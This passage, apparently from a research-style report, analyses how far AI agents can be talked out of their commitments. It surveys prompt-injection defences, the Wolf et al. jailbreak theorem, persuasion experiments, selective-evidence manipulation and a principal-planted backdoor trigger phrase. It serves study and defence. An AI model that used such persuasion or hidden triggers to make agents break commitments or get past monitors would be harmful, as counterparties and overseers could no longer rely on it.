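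Early decisions could also rule out such clauses. An AI might hastily bind itself to a demand that doesn't allow one. A developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, which would also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available.

### One narrow opening

An agent with a renegotiation clause ignores threats, pleas and clever reinterpretations, and responds only to a proposal that would leave both sides no worse off than carrying out their commitments. Unlike a completely unpersuadable agent, it therefore has a way out of a collision.

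The agent can't safely accept every proposal that is better for both sides than fighting. If it did, a latecomer could commit to taking 60 and then offer it 40. The agent would accept because 40 is better than nothing, which would make it as easy to exploit as an agent that always backs down. So the proposal must also leave the other side no better off than if it had conceded.

The same condition would protect the incumbent's threat of a price war. Once the entrant has entered, both firms are better off without a war, so a clause that required only mutual benefit would destroy the threat, much as renegotiation with the bank did. But if the clause also requires the entrant to hand over its profit of 2, the entrant gains nothing by entering, and the incumbent can call off the war without encouraging entry.

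A program can check these conditions from the two commitments and the payoffs, without weighing anyone's arguments. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that both sides know the payoffs, but in a real negotiation each side may misstate what it would lose in a fight or get by conceding. Someone who wants the agent to depart from its commitment more often will therefore try to mislead it about the payoffs.

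## Formal definitions of bounded persuadability

Bounded persuadability is a limit on how much later messages can change what an agent does. A counterparty needs to know how much messages of any kind could change the agent's actions, because someone who can't argue the agent out of its commitment may still mislead it about the facts. Anyone who guarantees bounded persuadability has to specify which action the guarantee protects, which messages and senders it covers, and how large an effect it allows.

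A guarantee of bounded persuadability could mean that certain messages have no effect, that each has only a small effect, that a message with a large effect is hard to find, or that messages rarely work on average. In the formulas below, π(default | *h*) is the probability that an agent with history *h* doesn't do what it promised.

### Messages with no effect

Noninterference is the property that a given class of inputs has no effect on a given class of actions. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it to computer security in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Armed forces used the idea to keep secret information from people without clearance. A commitment needs protection in the opposite direction,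 and *SPA* (2026), which describes a security system for AI agents, states the rule that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs.

Let *r*(*h*) be the agent's history with the excluded inputs deleted. Noninterference then requires that

if *r*(*h*) = *r*(*h*′), then π(*a* | *h*) = π(*a* | *h*′) for every committed action *a*.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent's history contains the firm's order, the payment and 50 emails from a rival. If the rival's emails are excluded inputs, the agent must be exactly as likely to do the work as it would be without them. A genuine release from the firm is not an excluded input, so it can still stop the agent. An agent that never does any work also meets this requirement, so the firm needs separate evidence that the agent performs when nobody interferes.

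A language model can't provide noninterference by itself. *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that a developer can tell a model which text is untrusted, but the model still computes its next word from all the text. The guarantee has to come from software around the model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built a small programming language for this purpose and proved its security with a proof-checking program.

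In their language, every piece of data carries a label, such as "untrusted", and anything computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. Once a model has read an untrusted email, all its later replies in that conversation are therefore untrusted. A program can avoid this by making a temporary copy of the conversation, having the model read the email there, and discarding the copy. Before a sensitive action, the program checks the label of whatever led to it and stops if the label is wrong. The data-cleaning agent could read the file in one conversation and decide whether to continue the job in another that never includes the file.

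Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL, an earlier and looser defence, can leak secrets. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the path the program takes, so a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step that would have changed a label. One such leak may reveal only a yes or a no, but a program that can retry freely can extract the whole secret one answer at a time.

Their own guarantee doesn't prevent untrusted text from affecting whether the program finishes, which matters for promises. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with either of two inputs, its results under the two inputs can differ by at most 2 percentage points. But a hostile message that makes the program stop before finishing every time doesn't violate the guarantee. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep an agent from sending money to a thief, but an agent that has promised to clean data breaks its promise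 if it stops before finishing.

The language also lets a programmer declare an untrusted value trustworthy. A data-cleaning program might do this with the answer to "Is the file readable?", because the agent should stop if the answer is no. A sender who can make the model give the wrong answer can then stop the job, but an auditor can find every such declaration in the code.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on simulated banking tasks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's success rate. *APPA* (2026) attributes much of the lost usefulness under strict labelling to labels that accumulate and are never removed, so after an agent reads one untrusted document, the system blocks it from doing much else.

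The firm's file raises a more basic problem because the agent has to read the file to clean it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that data can influence an agent's judgement without being disguised as a command. It proposes that the agent's decision should depend only on the part of the untrusted data that is relevant to the task, which is a weaker requirement than noninterference. This requirement is hard to apply. For example, a note in the file reading "rows 1 to 5,000 are already clean" is relevant if it is true, but the agent can't tell whether it is true without looking at the rows.

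### A limit on each message

A weaker guarantee lets messages have some effect but limits its size. For every message *m* in a stated set *M*,

π(default | *h*, *m*) ≤ π(default | *h*) + ε.

If ε is 0.001, no message in the set can raise the probability of default by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The effects of several messages can add up. If the limit holds for every history the agent might reach, including those that already contain hostile messages, then after *n* messages

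π(default | *h*, *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) ≤ π(default | *h*) + *n*ε.

An ε of 0.001 therefore allows an increase of up to 0.1 over 100 messages. Suppose the data-cleaning agent performs 90% of the time when nobody interferes, and the firm needs at least 60%. The firm can then tolerate 300 such messages.

The text the agent reads may use up this allowance quickly. If the firm's file has 100,000 cells of text and each counts as a message, ε would have to be 0.000003 or less. The developer could instead count the whole file as one message, so that ε applies only once, but then the limit would have to hold for anything an attacker could write in 100,000 cells.

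The limit must hold for every history. If it held only for the history at the time of the promise, two messages might together achieve what neither could alone. The first might tell the agent that the firm has a new manager, Ms Brandt, which changes nothing by itself. The second might be an email from Ms Brandt cancelling the job, which might have failed if the agent had never heard of her.

### A price on default

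For many purposes it is enough that a message causing default is too expensive to find. The property has to allow for luck, since a sender may hit on the right message at his first attempt. It therefore needs two further numbers, the highest probability of default that the counterparty accepts, *t*, and a small probability of a lucky find, δ:

Any search that costs less than *c* has probability at most δ of finding a message *m* for which π(default | *h*, *m*) > *t*.

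Suppose the agent drops the job only if it receives a four-digit code that the firm holds, and each guess costs the sender 0.01. Default is worth 3 to him, so he would spend at most 3, which limits him to 300 guesses and a 3% chance of success. He wouldn't make even one guess, because each is worth only 0.0003 on average. With an eight-digit code, 300 guesses would give him a chance of 3 in a million. In both cases a working message exists and the sender knows its format.

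Cryptography relies on the same kind of guarantee, since the key exists but would take too long to find. People trust a cipher because decades of attempts to solve the mathematical problem behind it have failed. A language model's refusal to break a promise rests on no comparable problem. If the model checks the code itself, a sender may be more likely to succeed by writing "I've lost the code, but the deadline is in an hour" than by guessing.

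The price of persuading an agent can fall if someone publishes a new method of attack, and a sender can spread that price over many agents that run on the same model. A guarantee based on this price should therefore include a date and the number of agents that a single discovery could affect.

### Average resistance

Studies of persuasion usually measure something weaker. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had language models try to convince each other of false statements, such as that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. They define a model's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate, averaged over the statements. In the notation used here, average resistance to default is

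*R* = 1 − Σ *w*(*m*) π(default | *h*, *m*),

where *w*(*m*) is the share of the test made up of message *m*. The agent determines the probabilities of default, but whoever designs the test chooses the weights.

Ju and colleagues found that persuading models given no instructions on technique kept repeating weak tactics, and even the best struggled to reach a 50% success rate. The researchers then told the models to use particular techniques from psychology. Appeals to scarcity raised the success rate by 15% when Llama-3.1-8B tried to persuade a copy of itself, while fluent wording worked particularly well on GPT-4o. No technique was best for every subject, so the researchers trained three persuaders on 3,000 examples to choose the technique that suited each statement, which raised success rates again. The listeners were the same throughout, so their measured resistance fell only because the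 persuaders improved.

Newer models show the same unevenness. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites with viruses, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security hole. Without advice, the models succeeded between 67% and 74% of the time on average. When another model that knew the right answer gave them malicious advice, their success rate fell by 40.6 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell by 75 points on the websites and by 10 on the code. (There were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind, so the individual figures are rough.)

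A counterparty who knew only the average would be badly wrong about Opus on either task. Even a very high average doesn't justify relying on an agent, because one easily found message could still make it default every time. It is safer to infer a high average from the difficulty of finding a message that causes default. If ordinary messages often caused it, anyone could find one by trying a few.

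### When evidence misleads

All four properties treat a message as something that pushes the agent towards default. But some messages contain evidence that the agent should respond to, such as evidence that a file contains stolen medical records. Probability theory limits how often honest evidence can mislead an agent that reasons correctly.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the file contains stolen records, and will stop working if it becomes 90% sure that it does. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. An agent that follows Bayes' rule multiplies its odds by this ratio. A belief of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 9 × 99 = 891 to make the agent stop.

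If the claim is false, the probability of seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least *k* is at most 1/*k*. Each such piece of evidence is at least *k* times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Their total probability can't exceed 1 if the claim is true, so it can't exceed 1/*k* if the claim is false. The probability that honest evidence persuades the agent that an innocent file contains stolen records is therefore at most 1/891.

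This limit doesn't weaken as messages accumulate, unlike the limit of ε per message. If a sender passes on every result as it comes in, the probability that the combined ratio ever reaches 891 is at most 1 in 891, even if the sender chooses when to stop.

A related limit covers true and false claims together. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use the rule that an agent's belief before seeing the evidence must equal the average of its possible beliefs afterward, weighted by how likely each is. If the agent starts at 1%, its belief can reach 90% in at most one case in 90. The two limits agree, since the 1% of files that do contain stolen records, plus 1/891 of the other 99%, make exactly 1 in 90. Even a sender who designs the whole investigation, like the lobbyists who commissioned a study for the regulator, can't exceed this limit if the agent knows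 the design and the sender reports the result truthfully.

#### A sender who chooses what to show

The limit fails when the agent treats a selection of the evidence as if it were all of the evidence. Suppose many independent tests for stolen records each give a warning for half of the files that contain them and for 5% of the files that don't. One warning then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and three warnings together have a ratio of 1,000, which is enough to stop the agent.

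| What the sender does with an innocent file | Chance that he can show three warnings |
|---|---|
| Runs three tests and reports them all | 1 in 8,000 |
| Runs 60 tests and reports only warnings | 58% |
| Runs 120 tests and reports only warnings | 94% |

Every warning he reports is genuine. But if he runs 60 tests and gets three warnings, the other 57 tests each roughly halve the odds that the file contains stolen records, and a full report would have left the agent almost certain that it contains none.

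An agent can protect itself by considering how the evidence reached it. It has learned only that this sender chose to show it three warnings. A sender who wants the job stopped could probably have done that with any file, so the likelihood ratio of the message is close to 1. The same reasoning applies to invented evidence, because anyone can type a false test result.

Cheng and You found that language models can learn to reveal information selectively. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to shift another model's opinion, and even a small model became much more persuasive. To check that the listening model could reasonably stand in for a rational listener, they asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts. The reviewers generally found that its opinions moved in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. The limits on misleading evidence depend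 on a much stronger assumption, that the agent calculates exactly.

#### Arguments that add no evidence

A perfect reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows, so an argument containing no new facts would never change its mind. Language models are not perfect reasoners, and Ju and colleagues found that repeating a claim made it noticeably more persuasive, although repetition adds no evidence. A limit on misleading evidence also doesn't cover messages like the one that won the Freysa prize fund, which changed how the agent read its own rule.

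An agent may judge the evidence correctly and still act against its judgement. Robinson and colleagues asked their models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Every model rated malicious advice negatively on average, though the same models had often followed such advice. The researchers then wrote a program that uses these ratings and an estimate of the agent's ability to decide when to listen to the adviser. The program restored much of the performance lost to malicious advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice. Limiting what an agent believes therefore does not guarantee a limit on its actions, unless some mechanism makes it act on those beliefs.

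### A theorem against any limit

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. This suggests that the probability of persuading a language model cannot be kept below any limit short of certainty if the model may receive messages of any length.

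They assume that the model's probability for a whole text is a mixture of two components:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text).

P₋ is the component that behaves badly, P₊ is the one that behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. P₋ must keep behaving badly after any prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from P₊, which means that the log-likelihood ratio of P₋ to P₊ must average more than β for each new sentence drawn from P₋.

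The proof uses the same arithmetic as the discussion of evidence. A prompt *s* changes the odds between the two components to

α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*).

Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each 100 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. After three sentences the odds are about even, and after four they are 100 to 1 in favour of the bad component. The model then continues the text as though it came from P₋.

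Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1. They show that a prompt exists that brings the model's average score to within η of the bad component's level or below, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/η + log 4).

Their experiments with Meta's Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With η at 0.01, the formula gives:

| Initial weight of the bad component | β = 5 | β = 20 |
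|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 66 million (log 1/α = 18) | 4.8 sentences | 1.2 sentences |
| About 1 in 11 trillion (log 1/α = 30) | 7.2 sentences | 1.8 sentences |

Extra safety training therefore achieves little by this measure. With β at 5, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences to the prompt. Generating 1,000 replies and always using the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

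Fixed instructions at the start of the conversation also give limited protection, because the prompt needed to overcome them grows only in proportion to their length. Wolf and colleagues found that the model's own replies make the attack harder, since a polite refusal is more probable under P₊. An attacker who spreads the attempt over a conversation therefore has to write more in total than one who sends a single long prompt.

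Under a further assumption, the theorem also implies that most sufficiently long prompts drawn at random from the bad component will work, so an attacker with access to that component wouldn't have to search for one. Nobody can extract the component from a real model, but Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the unwanted trait and used it to write prompts. Given these prompts, the original model began to show the trait after about three sentences, close to what their theory predicted.

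#### Whether the assumptions hold

A small probability of default doesn't by itself make an agent persuadable. If an agent ignores its messages and defaults at random on 1% of its jobs, no message changes that rate, so ε is zero. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because the theorem requires a bad component, meaning a pattern of behavior that the model can enter and stay in, defaulting on job after job.

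Wolf and colleagues give some evidence that language models are like this. Llama models represent examples of good and bad behaviour in separate clusters, and the results of the prompting experiments fit the theory fairly well. But the experiments tested traits such as agreeableness in models from 2023, and none of them involved a promise. Wolf and colleagues describe their division into components as only one way to model a language model's personas, and leave others to test how well it fits real models.

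The theorem also assumes that the model treats the attacker's words as evidence about which character is writing. A model that had learned to tell its own words from other people's would have less reason to do this. Better training could make the assumption less accurate, though it is unclear by how much. Wolf and colleagues suggest methods that adjust the model's internal state while it runs. Their proof doesn't cover these methods because it concerns models that stay fixed after training.

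Later impossibility results use different assumptions. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers wrappers, programs that process a prompt before the model receives it. If the wrapper and the model respond smoothly to small changes, some prompts exactly on the boundary of acceptable behaviour must get past the wrapper unchanged. Where behaviour worsens steeply beyond the boundary, some clearly unsafe prompts get through as well. The paper acknowledges that the boundary result is harmless if behaviour there is still acceptable, and that the set of clearly unsafe prompts that get through can be empty. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that if a model's responses vary smoothly enough, one setting of its parameters can't exactly match two different ideals, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. The proof doesn't establish how closely one setting could approximate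 both, which is what matters in practice.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), despite its similar title, is about how good a model's replies can be on average when training may change the model only by a given amount. It does not establish a limit on what a hostile message can do.

### Limits that researchers have proved

Other researchers have proved limits for language models that cover a narrower set of messages. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and uses the majority result. If each altered copy has an independent 80% chance of defeating an attack, a majority of 11 copies will defeat it 98.8% of the time. If each copy's chance is only 40%, the majority will defeat it 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

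The guarantee therefore depends on how fragile the attack is. The original proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the more plausible assumption that it usually fails. Both assumptions suit attacks made of meaningless strings of characters, which a few changes can ruin, but not persuasion, because a convincing email is still convincing with several typos.

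*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) deletes random parts of the prompt instead. The standard technique for image recognition adds a little random noise to every pixel, but there is no obvious way to do this to a word. The defence leaves the developer's instructions intact and assumes the attack is confined to the user's query, but an attack on the data-cleaning agent could come through the file or an email.

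*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) gave a limit on how often small changes to an input can lead a model to give a bad answer. If the model's original answer was acceptable, a changed input can produce a bad answer only by producing a different one. A model that gives the same answer to 99% of the changed inputs can therefore give a bad answer to at most 1% of them. The paper states that this limit does not cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, because they are not small changes.

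In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, since its answer may differ on each run. The prompt can be of any kind, but each bound applies to only one prompt. If none of 1,000 answers is harmful, the probability is below 0.53%, with 99% confidence. They also search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up the probabilities of those they find, which gives a lower bound on the true probability.

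If applied to a promise, their method would limit π(default | *h*, *m*) for a single message *m*. A worst-case guarantee needs the same limit for every message, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10<sup>94</sup> different 20-token messages. None of these results provides a useful ε for an agent that reads ordinary emails from people who want it to default.

### Which property would justify reliance

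Suppose again that the data-cleaning agent performs 90% of the time when nobody interferes, and that the firm needs *q*, the probability of performance, to be at least 0.6.

| What the firm knows about the agent | What follows for *q* |
|---|---|
| Hostile messages have no effect on whether it does the work | *q* is 0.9 |
| Each message adds at most 0.001 to the probability of default | *q* is at least 0.6 for up to 300 messages |
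| A search costing less than 3 has at most a 3% chance of finding a message that raises the probability of default above 0.2 | *q* is at least 0.77 if nobody would spend 3 or more |
| It resists 99% of the messages in a test | Nothing, if the sender can choose his message |

The price on default, meaning the minimum cost of finding a message that makes the agent break its commitment, fits the argument about reliance best, because that argument concerns only messages that a hostile person would find worth looking for. This minimum is very hard to establish, since it must hold for every method of search, including those nobody has invented yet. A limit on the effect of each message would be enough without any assumption about the sender's budget, but the theorem of Wolf and colleagues gives serious reason to doubt that a language model can meet such a limit when messages can be of any length.

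Noninterference is the strictest of the four definitions, but it is the only one with a machine-checked proof about working language-model agents. The proof is possible because it concerns the program around the model, which can keep untrusted text from affecting a decision however the model would have interpreted that text. A developer could use such a program to protect the decision to drop the job, and add a time limit on each step so that a message can't stall the program forever. The firm could then prove that no email will make the agent drop the job, but could only estimate how likely a sentence in the file is to spoil the work.

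## What a counterparty could check

A limit on an agent's persuadability helps the data-cleaning firm only if the firm can check, before it pays, that the agent it is hiring has that limit. The firm might read the agent's instructions and code, test it with hostile messages, examine how its software separates trusted from untrusted text, or ask for evidence of which program is running.

### Reading the instructions and the code

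An agent built on a language model consists of written instructions, program code, and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The instructions show the firm what the principal has asked the agent to do, and the code shows what the agent can do.

Empty promises are easy to catch by reading the agent's code. Tang and colleagues point out that an empty promise is already defective when the agent makes it, whereas other broken promises go wrong later. If the agent has no tool that can save a file, the firm knows without any test that the agent can't deliver clean data. The code also shows who can write to the agent during the job, and whether the principal can change the agent's instructions after the firm has paid.

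A firm can learn much less from a model's weights than from a program's code. If the code contains the rule "stop only if the firm presses the cancel button", the firm can see what the program will do with any message. It can't find such a rule by reading the weights. It can test the model on one message, but the model may respond differently to the next. This is why people could read Freysa's public code and instructions and still not know which message would win.

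A dishonest principal could train the model to drop a job whenever its input contains a certain odd phrase, then send the phrase once the firm has paid. If the agent were ordinary code, the firm could find the line that checks for the phrase, but it would probably find nothing in the model's weights and is unlikely to hit on the phrase in testing.

Sharing the weights also helps attackers, since a rival who has them can privately test messages on the agent. The principal could show the weights only to an auditor, but the firm would then learn only the auditor's verdict and would have to trust that the auditor examined the version it is hiring.

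### Why no program can check every agent

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no program can correctly tell, for every agent an attacker may have rewritten, whether that agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility in given surroundings. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The same proof applies to whether an agent has any chance of ever breaking a promise.

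No checker can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever break a promise such as never deleting a firm's data. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose the checker existed. Take any program P, and build an agent that promises never to delete the data, but runs P in the background and deletes the data if P stops. This agent breaks its promise exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

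The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every agent, but a counterparty may still be able to check a particular agent. For example, a two-line program that only stores the data plainly keeps its promise. The theorem also applies only when there is no time limit. If the promise expires after 30 days, a checker can simulate 30 days of the agent's operation and see whether it keeps the promise. A language model doing a job with a deadline is similarly bounded, because it performs a limited number of calculations on a text of limited length.

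Nayebi concludes that practical oversight has to restrict the kinds of agent it covers, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. He doubts that people will restrict the kinds of agent they build. But a single firm can refuse to hire an agent it can't check.

#### What remains decidable

Nayebi claims that when the number of steps is limited, a fast randomised test can settle whether an agent's chance of a violation is zero, and calls this bounded case a "decidable island". The test runs the agent repeatedly in simulation, adds noise to protect privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter.

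Passing this test supports a weaker conclusion than the one claimed, because an agent that defaults in one run out of five would usually pass. The data-cleaning firm could accept that agent at a price of 6, where it can tolerate a 40% chance of default, but not at a price of 9, where it can tolerate only 10%. Repeated runs can't establish that the chance of default is exactly zero. A fast, exact test for zero would also have to solve hard puzzles. An agent could guess a puzzle's answer at random and default only if the guess is right, so its chance of default would be zero only if the puzzle had no answer.

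The theorem and the test both treat the agent's surroundings as given, including the messages it will receive. The firm wants to know whether any message from a hostile sender would make the agent default. A checker could in principle answer this for a bounded agent by trying every possible message, but there are far too many to try, even among short messages.

Nayebi also says that the check can be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone of a fact without revealing anything else, so the model's weights can stay private. But in the paper's proof, the agent's owner sends the checker nothing, and the checker runs the test itself. The checker must therefore either have the agent already or trust someone who has it to answer the checker's questions honestly.

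The paper's main result covers only agents that pursue five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to human approval first and ordinary usefulness last. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned its objectives imperfectly. The limit weakens quickly as the job gets longer. If each step counts 0.3 times as much as the one before, the limit for ten steps is about 73,000 times the limit for one, so the proof is informative only if the agent's errors are tiny. Even a perfect agent of this kind would stop cleaning the data if its principal told it to, so the firm would still need a deposit.

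### What a clean test record is worth

Testing doesn't require access to the weights. Suppose the firm gives the agent 3,000 practice jobs, sends it a message against each one, and the agent never defaults. If the true default rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no defaults is (1 − *p*) to the power 3,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. At that rate, an otherwise reliable agent could receive 510 messages before *q*, the probability that it does the work, fell below 0.6.

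This holds only for messages like those the firm tried, and only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 messages were 100 rewordings of each of 30 arguments, and the agent's response depends mainly on the argument, the firm has effectively run only 30 trials. The default rate could then be as high as 9.5%, and the agent could safely receive only five messages.

Wei and colleagues allow for this in their office-chat experiment. One faulty chore accounts for all of GPT-6.1 Sol's baseline failures, so their 95% interval for its 17% failure rate runs from 0 to 50%. Treating the 36 runs as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 8–32%. When they reran two models with different wording, the main errors remained, but the wording affected how often a model consulted the person it owed.

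A test of persuasion also needs a comparison, because a model may change its answer when merely asked again. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that make estimates for financial audits. One follow-up message thanks the agent and asks it to confirm or revise its estimate, to measure how much a second request alone changes the estimate. Other messages report that a colleague or an outside reviewer disagrees, without giving reasons, because reasons would mix pressure with information. The firm could similarly send some agents a neutral reminder, others an objection without reasons, and others false evidence, to learn which kind of message makes them default.

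#### Paying people to find the message

To learn about hostile senders, the firm needs testers who search for a message that works. The principal could offer a bounty of 50 to anyone who can make the agent break a practice promise. If skilled people know about the offer and nobody claims it, a working message probably costs more than 50 to find. A bounty comes closer than ordinary testing to measuring the price on default.

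A dishonest finder won't hand over a message for a bounty of 50 if it works on a thousand agents that run on the same model and each default is worth 3 to him. The bounty also fails if the agent can tell practice promises from real ones and keeps the practice ones more reliably. The firm could partly avoid this second problem by hiring the agent for small real jobs and sending it hostile messages while it works.

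### What persuasion experiments have found

Published experiments can help a firm choose which agents to test, though few involve promises and many used old models. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested how long models keep a correct answer. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a text is hateful. Each model read arguments for the wrong answer, written by GPT-4o, over up to four turns. After each turn, the researchers asked the question again separately and kept the reply out of the conversation, because a model may say it rejects an argument and still change its answer.

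The table gives the percentage of questions on which the arguments did not turn a right answer into a wrong one:

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

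These scores overstate the resistance of models that know little, because a question that a model got wrong at the start counts as resisted. This may partly explain why the smaller Qwen model scores higher than the larger one on two of the three subjects. But it can't explain the low scores, which show that a model that resists persuasion on one subject may yield to it on another.

Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give way sooner. Training them on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 98.6% and Mistral's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but left the Llama models below 14%. All six models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

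#### Reasoning and sheer length

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested whether models resist persuasion better if they reason before answering. They had one model argue for a wrong option on multiple-choice questions that another model, the listener, had answered correctly. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the listener reduced the persuader's success rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, or by 10.4 points if the persuader also showed its own reasoning.

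Showing its reasoning made the persuader much more successful, but good reasoning was not required:

| What the persuader added to its argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Random filler of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

The content still had some effect, since borrowed reasoning that didn't fit the argument made it less convincing. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025. If newer models have the same weakness, a firm that tests only short, clever messages will miss it. The tests should also include long and repetitive messages, which take a sender almost no effort to write.

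#### Newer models and agents that hold money

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports tests of somewhat newer models, in which one model argues with another that already holds an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking gave way at rates of 6% to 27%, whichever of three models argued with them. Holding an opinion is different from keeping a promise, but if the same rates applied to the data-cleaning agent, the firm could tolerate eight hostile conversations at the lower rate and only one at the higher. Opus 4.6 is also older than the Opus versions in the latest prompt-injection tests.

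*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to a trade. In 1,049 games among fifteen agents, one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, while another tried to raise money from it for a cause. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

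This is encouraging for the firm, which can test the agent before hiring it but can't choose who will write to it later. Even a short test is informative, because holders that usually refused the opening request tended to lose least, and when a holder's first gift was more than $50, it went on to give everything away in 95% of games. But the askers were not allowed to threaten or deceive, and nobody tailored their messages to a particular holder, so a determined attacker might make much more difference than these askers did.

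#### From opinions to work

An agent's stated opinions may not show how it will do its work. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about a controversial subject and then gave them an unrelated task. On web research, these agents took 56% longer and visited 16.3% more sites than agents that had a neutral conversation first.

Persuasion may not be the cause. Agents that had no conversation also took longer and visited more sites than the neutral group, so the neutral conversation itself may have changed the agents' behaviour. The effect was also similar whether or not an agent had changed its mind, and agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger effects. In a separate test, the researchers told agents just before the task that they believed or disbelieved a claim. The believers made 28% fewer searches than the disbelievers. Most of this work used GPT-4.1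 nano, a small model from 2025.

To find out whether hostile messages affect the cleaning, the firm should therefore inspect the cleaned data, because asking the agent whether it still intends to do the job is not enough. The office-chat experiment showed what agents, including GPT-6.1 Sol, did about an actual promise, but nobody searched for a message that would work, so a firm with a large job would still need its own tests.

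### Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

A developer can also arrange the software so that certain actions don't depend on whether a message persuades the model. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this with two models. One reads only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values such as a corrected name. Separate software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and blocks any action that breaks a stated rule.

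For the data-cleaning job, the program might send each row of the file in turn to the second model for correction, remove duplicates, save the result and send it to the firm. The first model writes this program before anything opens the file. If row 40,000 contains the sentence "The firm has cancelled the job", that can't remove a step, because nothing that reads the sentence can change the program. The firm, or anyone it hires to check the code, can read the program before the firm pays.

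The guarantee covers which steps the software takes and where it sends the result, but not how well the second model corrects each row. A row might contain the words "already checked, leave as it is", and the model might then leave it uncorrected. The developer can limit the damage by giving each row its own conversation. If one row in a hundred contains such a note, the firm then loses about 1% of the corrections, whereas in a single long conversation one note might spoil every row that follows.

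This isolation makes the agent less capable. A model that sees one row at a time can't link "J. Smith" in one row to the same person listed as "John Smith" in another. A program written before the file is opened can't adapt to an unexpected format. Strict rules also reduce capability, and they halved CaMeL's success rate on simulated banking tasks.

The firm gains nothing from this design, however, if the principal shows it one program and runs another.

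### Checking which agent is running

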